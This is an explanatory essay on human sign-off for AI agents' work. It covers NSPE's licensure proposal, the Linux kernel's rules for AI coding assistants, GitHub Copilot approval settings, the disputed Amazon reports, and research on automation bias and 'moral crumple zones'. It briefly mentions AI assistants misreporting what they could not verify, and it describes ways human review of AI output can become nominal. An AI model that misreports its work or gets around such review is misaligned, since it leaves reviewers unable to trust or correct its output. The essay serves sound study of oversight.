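Most American software developers have no licence a board could suspend. NSPE's *Position Statement No. 03-1774—Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposes that people who design, develop or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety should meet the standards of engineering licensure. In comments to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NSPE also asked that a licensed engineer or a "duly certified" individual take part in AI development, with authority to approve or reject a project's process and methods.

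Under the proposal from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a licensed engineer would approve how developers build and test the agent, much as physicians approve a standing order. Someone would still have to judge each output when the agent is used. NSPE represents licensed engineers, who would gain work and influence from the change, but its proposal would fill a gap. An engineer who seals an AI-designed beam can lose her licence, while the developer who decided how much testing the agent needed usually has no licence.

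The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, has a sign-off rule that does not depend on professional licences. Contributors add a "Signed-off-by" line to each change to certify that they have the right to submit the code. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add that line because only humans can legally make the certification. The person submitting the change must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the kernel's licensing terms, add their own line and take full responsibility for the change.

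The document also limits what the assistant does before the person signs. An assistant that finds a significant bug must try to reproduce it and must drop any fix that doesn't work. It must state plainly what it could not build or test, because unverified reports waste kernel maintainers' time. It may never send anything itself. A person therefore signs before anything is sent, as engineering rules also require, but a contributor can comply without having directed the agent's work.

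The rule came out of a 2025 meeting of kernel maintainers. Sasha Levin, a developer who pushed for the rule, promised to write it down but did not commit to enforcing it, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*. Enforcement would be difficult anyway, since contributors add the same text whether they read every line or none. The project's main protection is that maintainers can refuse changes from people who have wasted their time.

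GitHub, which hosts software projects, lets a project require approvals before anyone merges a change. Under its *Review output from Copilot*, a developer who asks the Copilot agent to write a change cannot supply one of those approvals, so another reviewer must approve it. NSPE's position on responsible charge, by contrast, has the same engineer direct and review the design. A project that adopted both rules would have one person who understood how the change came about and another with no stake in defending it.

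Project administrators can relax other controls. GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor, so automated jobs on its changes do not start until a person approves them, partly because those jobs may have access to passwords and other secrets. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that lets teams willing to accept the risk skip this step. In September, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that Copilot's approval could count towards the required number of approvals. The feature is off by default, and the approval lapses if someone adds new code. In a project that requires one approval, turning the feature on could let a developer's change go through without a second person reading it.

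Companies can also require approval from someone more senior, though the best-known such requirement may not exist. In March 2026, after outages on Amazon's shopping site, the Financial Times reported that senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites both that report and Amazon's statement that it had no such requirement. Amazon later called reports of new approval requirements false and said that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools.

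*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an internal note by the executive in charge promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. That could mean extra tests or slower releases, without a senior signature. Senior review limited to AI-written code would also have missed the change behind the AI-related incident. By Amazon's account, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and no AI-written code was involved.

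### Whether people can do the checking

A more basic objection is that people cannot perform the oversight these rules require. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, policies and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by automated means, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement without defining the term precisely.

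Green found little evidence that any of the three approaches worked. Token human involvement could be enough to avoid a ban on solely automated decisions. London police judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges did override risk-prediction software, but often to detain defendants it recommended for release. Training reduced automation bias without removing it, and explanations sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more.

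Green also sees a contradiction in human oversight. Organisations adopt an algorithm because it performs better than people, then ask those people to judge its output, which can be harder than doing the task. This objection is weaker for some professional work. An engineer may find it much easier to check a proposed layout against the building code than to find a good layout among thousands. Many of Green's examples concern predictions about defendants or families, which a reviewer cannot check at the time. He also cites a child-welfare agency whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and he says it is an open question whether human oversight can be improved.

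Some of the guidance Green reviewed treats frequent agreement with the software as a sign that the human reviewer contributes little. That test would not work for a reliable agent, because if 99 percent of its designs are sound, a perfect reviewer approves 99 percent of them and a reviewer who never opens the files approves 100 percent.

Green recommends that agencies produce evidence that human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and then obtain public approval. A company could apply the first part of this proposal to sign-off by planting defects among the agent's items and counting how many the signer catches. Twenty planted defects would be enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches 30 percent from one who catches 88 percent, but not one who catches 60 percent from one who catches 70 percent. The company would have to track the planted items so that none reached a building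 or a patient. If the signer missed most of the defects, the company would have good reason to give her fewer items or stop presenting her signature as a safeguard.

### Who takes the blame

Green also objects that oversight rules move blame from the institutions that choose an algorithm to the people who operate it. After a faulty facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the companies behind the system blamed human operators, and the police chief blamed poor detective work. The chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The detective should have investigated properly, but he had not chosen the system.

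*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a situation in which a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system's reputation. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from the level in a tank. Because the tank stayed full, they shut off pumps that should have kept running. Early news coverage blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but argues that the coverage obscured the part played by the control room's design and by managers who had ignored weeks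 of trouble with clogged filters.

The rules on responsible charge partly answer this objection, because they place blame on engineers who had control or should have exercised it. Gillum was not a moral crumple zone, because he ran the firm that designed the Hyatt walkways and could have insisted that someone review the drawings. Nor was Collip, who chose to sign agreements with a dozen or so nurse practitioners.

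An employee who signs for an agent may have less control over the work than a professional engineer does. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors tells engineers that they keep complete responsibility for the work "regardless of the degree of AI assistance". That is fair to an engineer who decides how much to delegate, but less fair to an employee whose manager chose the agent and set the weekly target. At the software company where human reviews declined, the reviewers had not set the goal of doubling each engineer's output.

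A licensed engineer who doesn't have time to examine the work can refuse to seal it, and has good legal reason to. An unlicensed reviewer has only the authority her employer allows. If she has 40 hours to review 200 items, that authority has to include holding back the ones she hasn't had time to examine.
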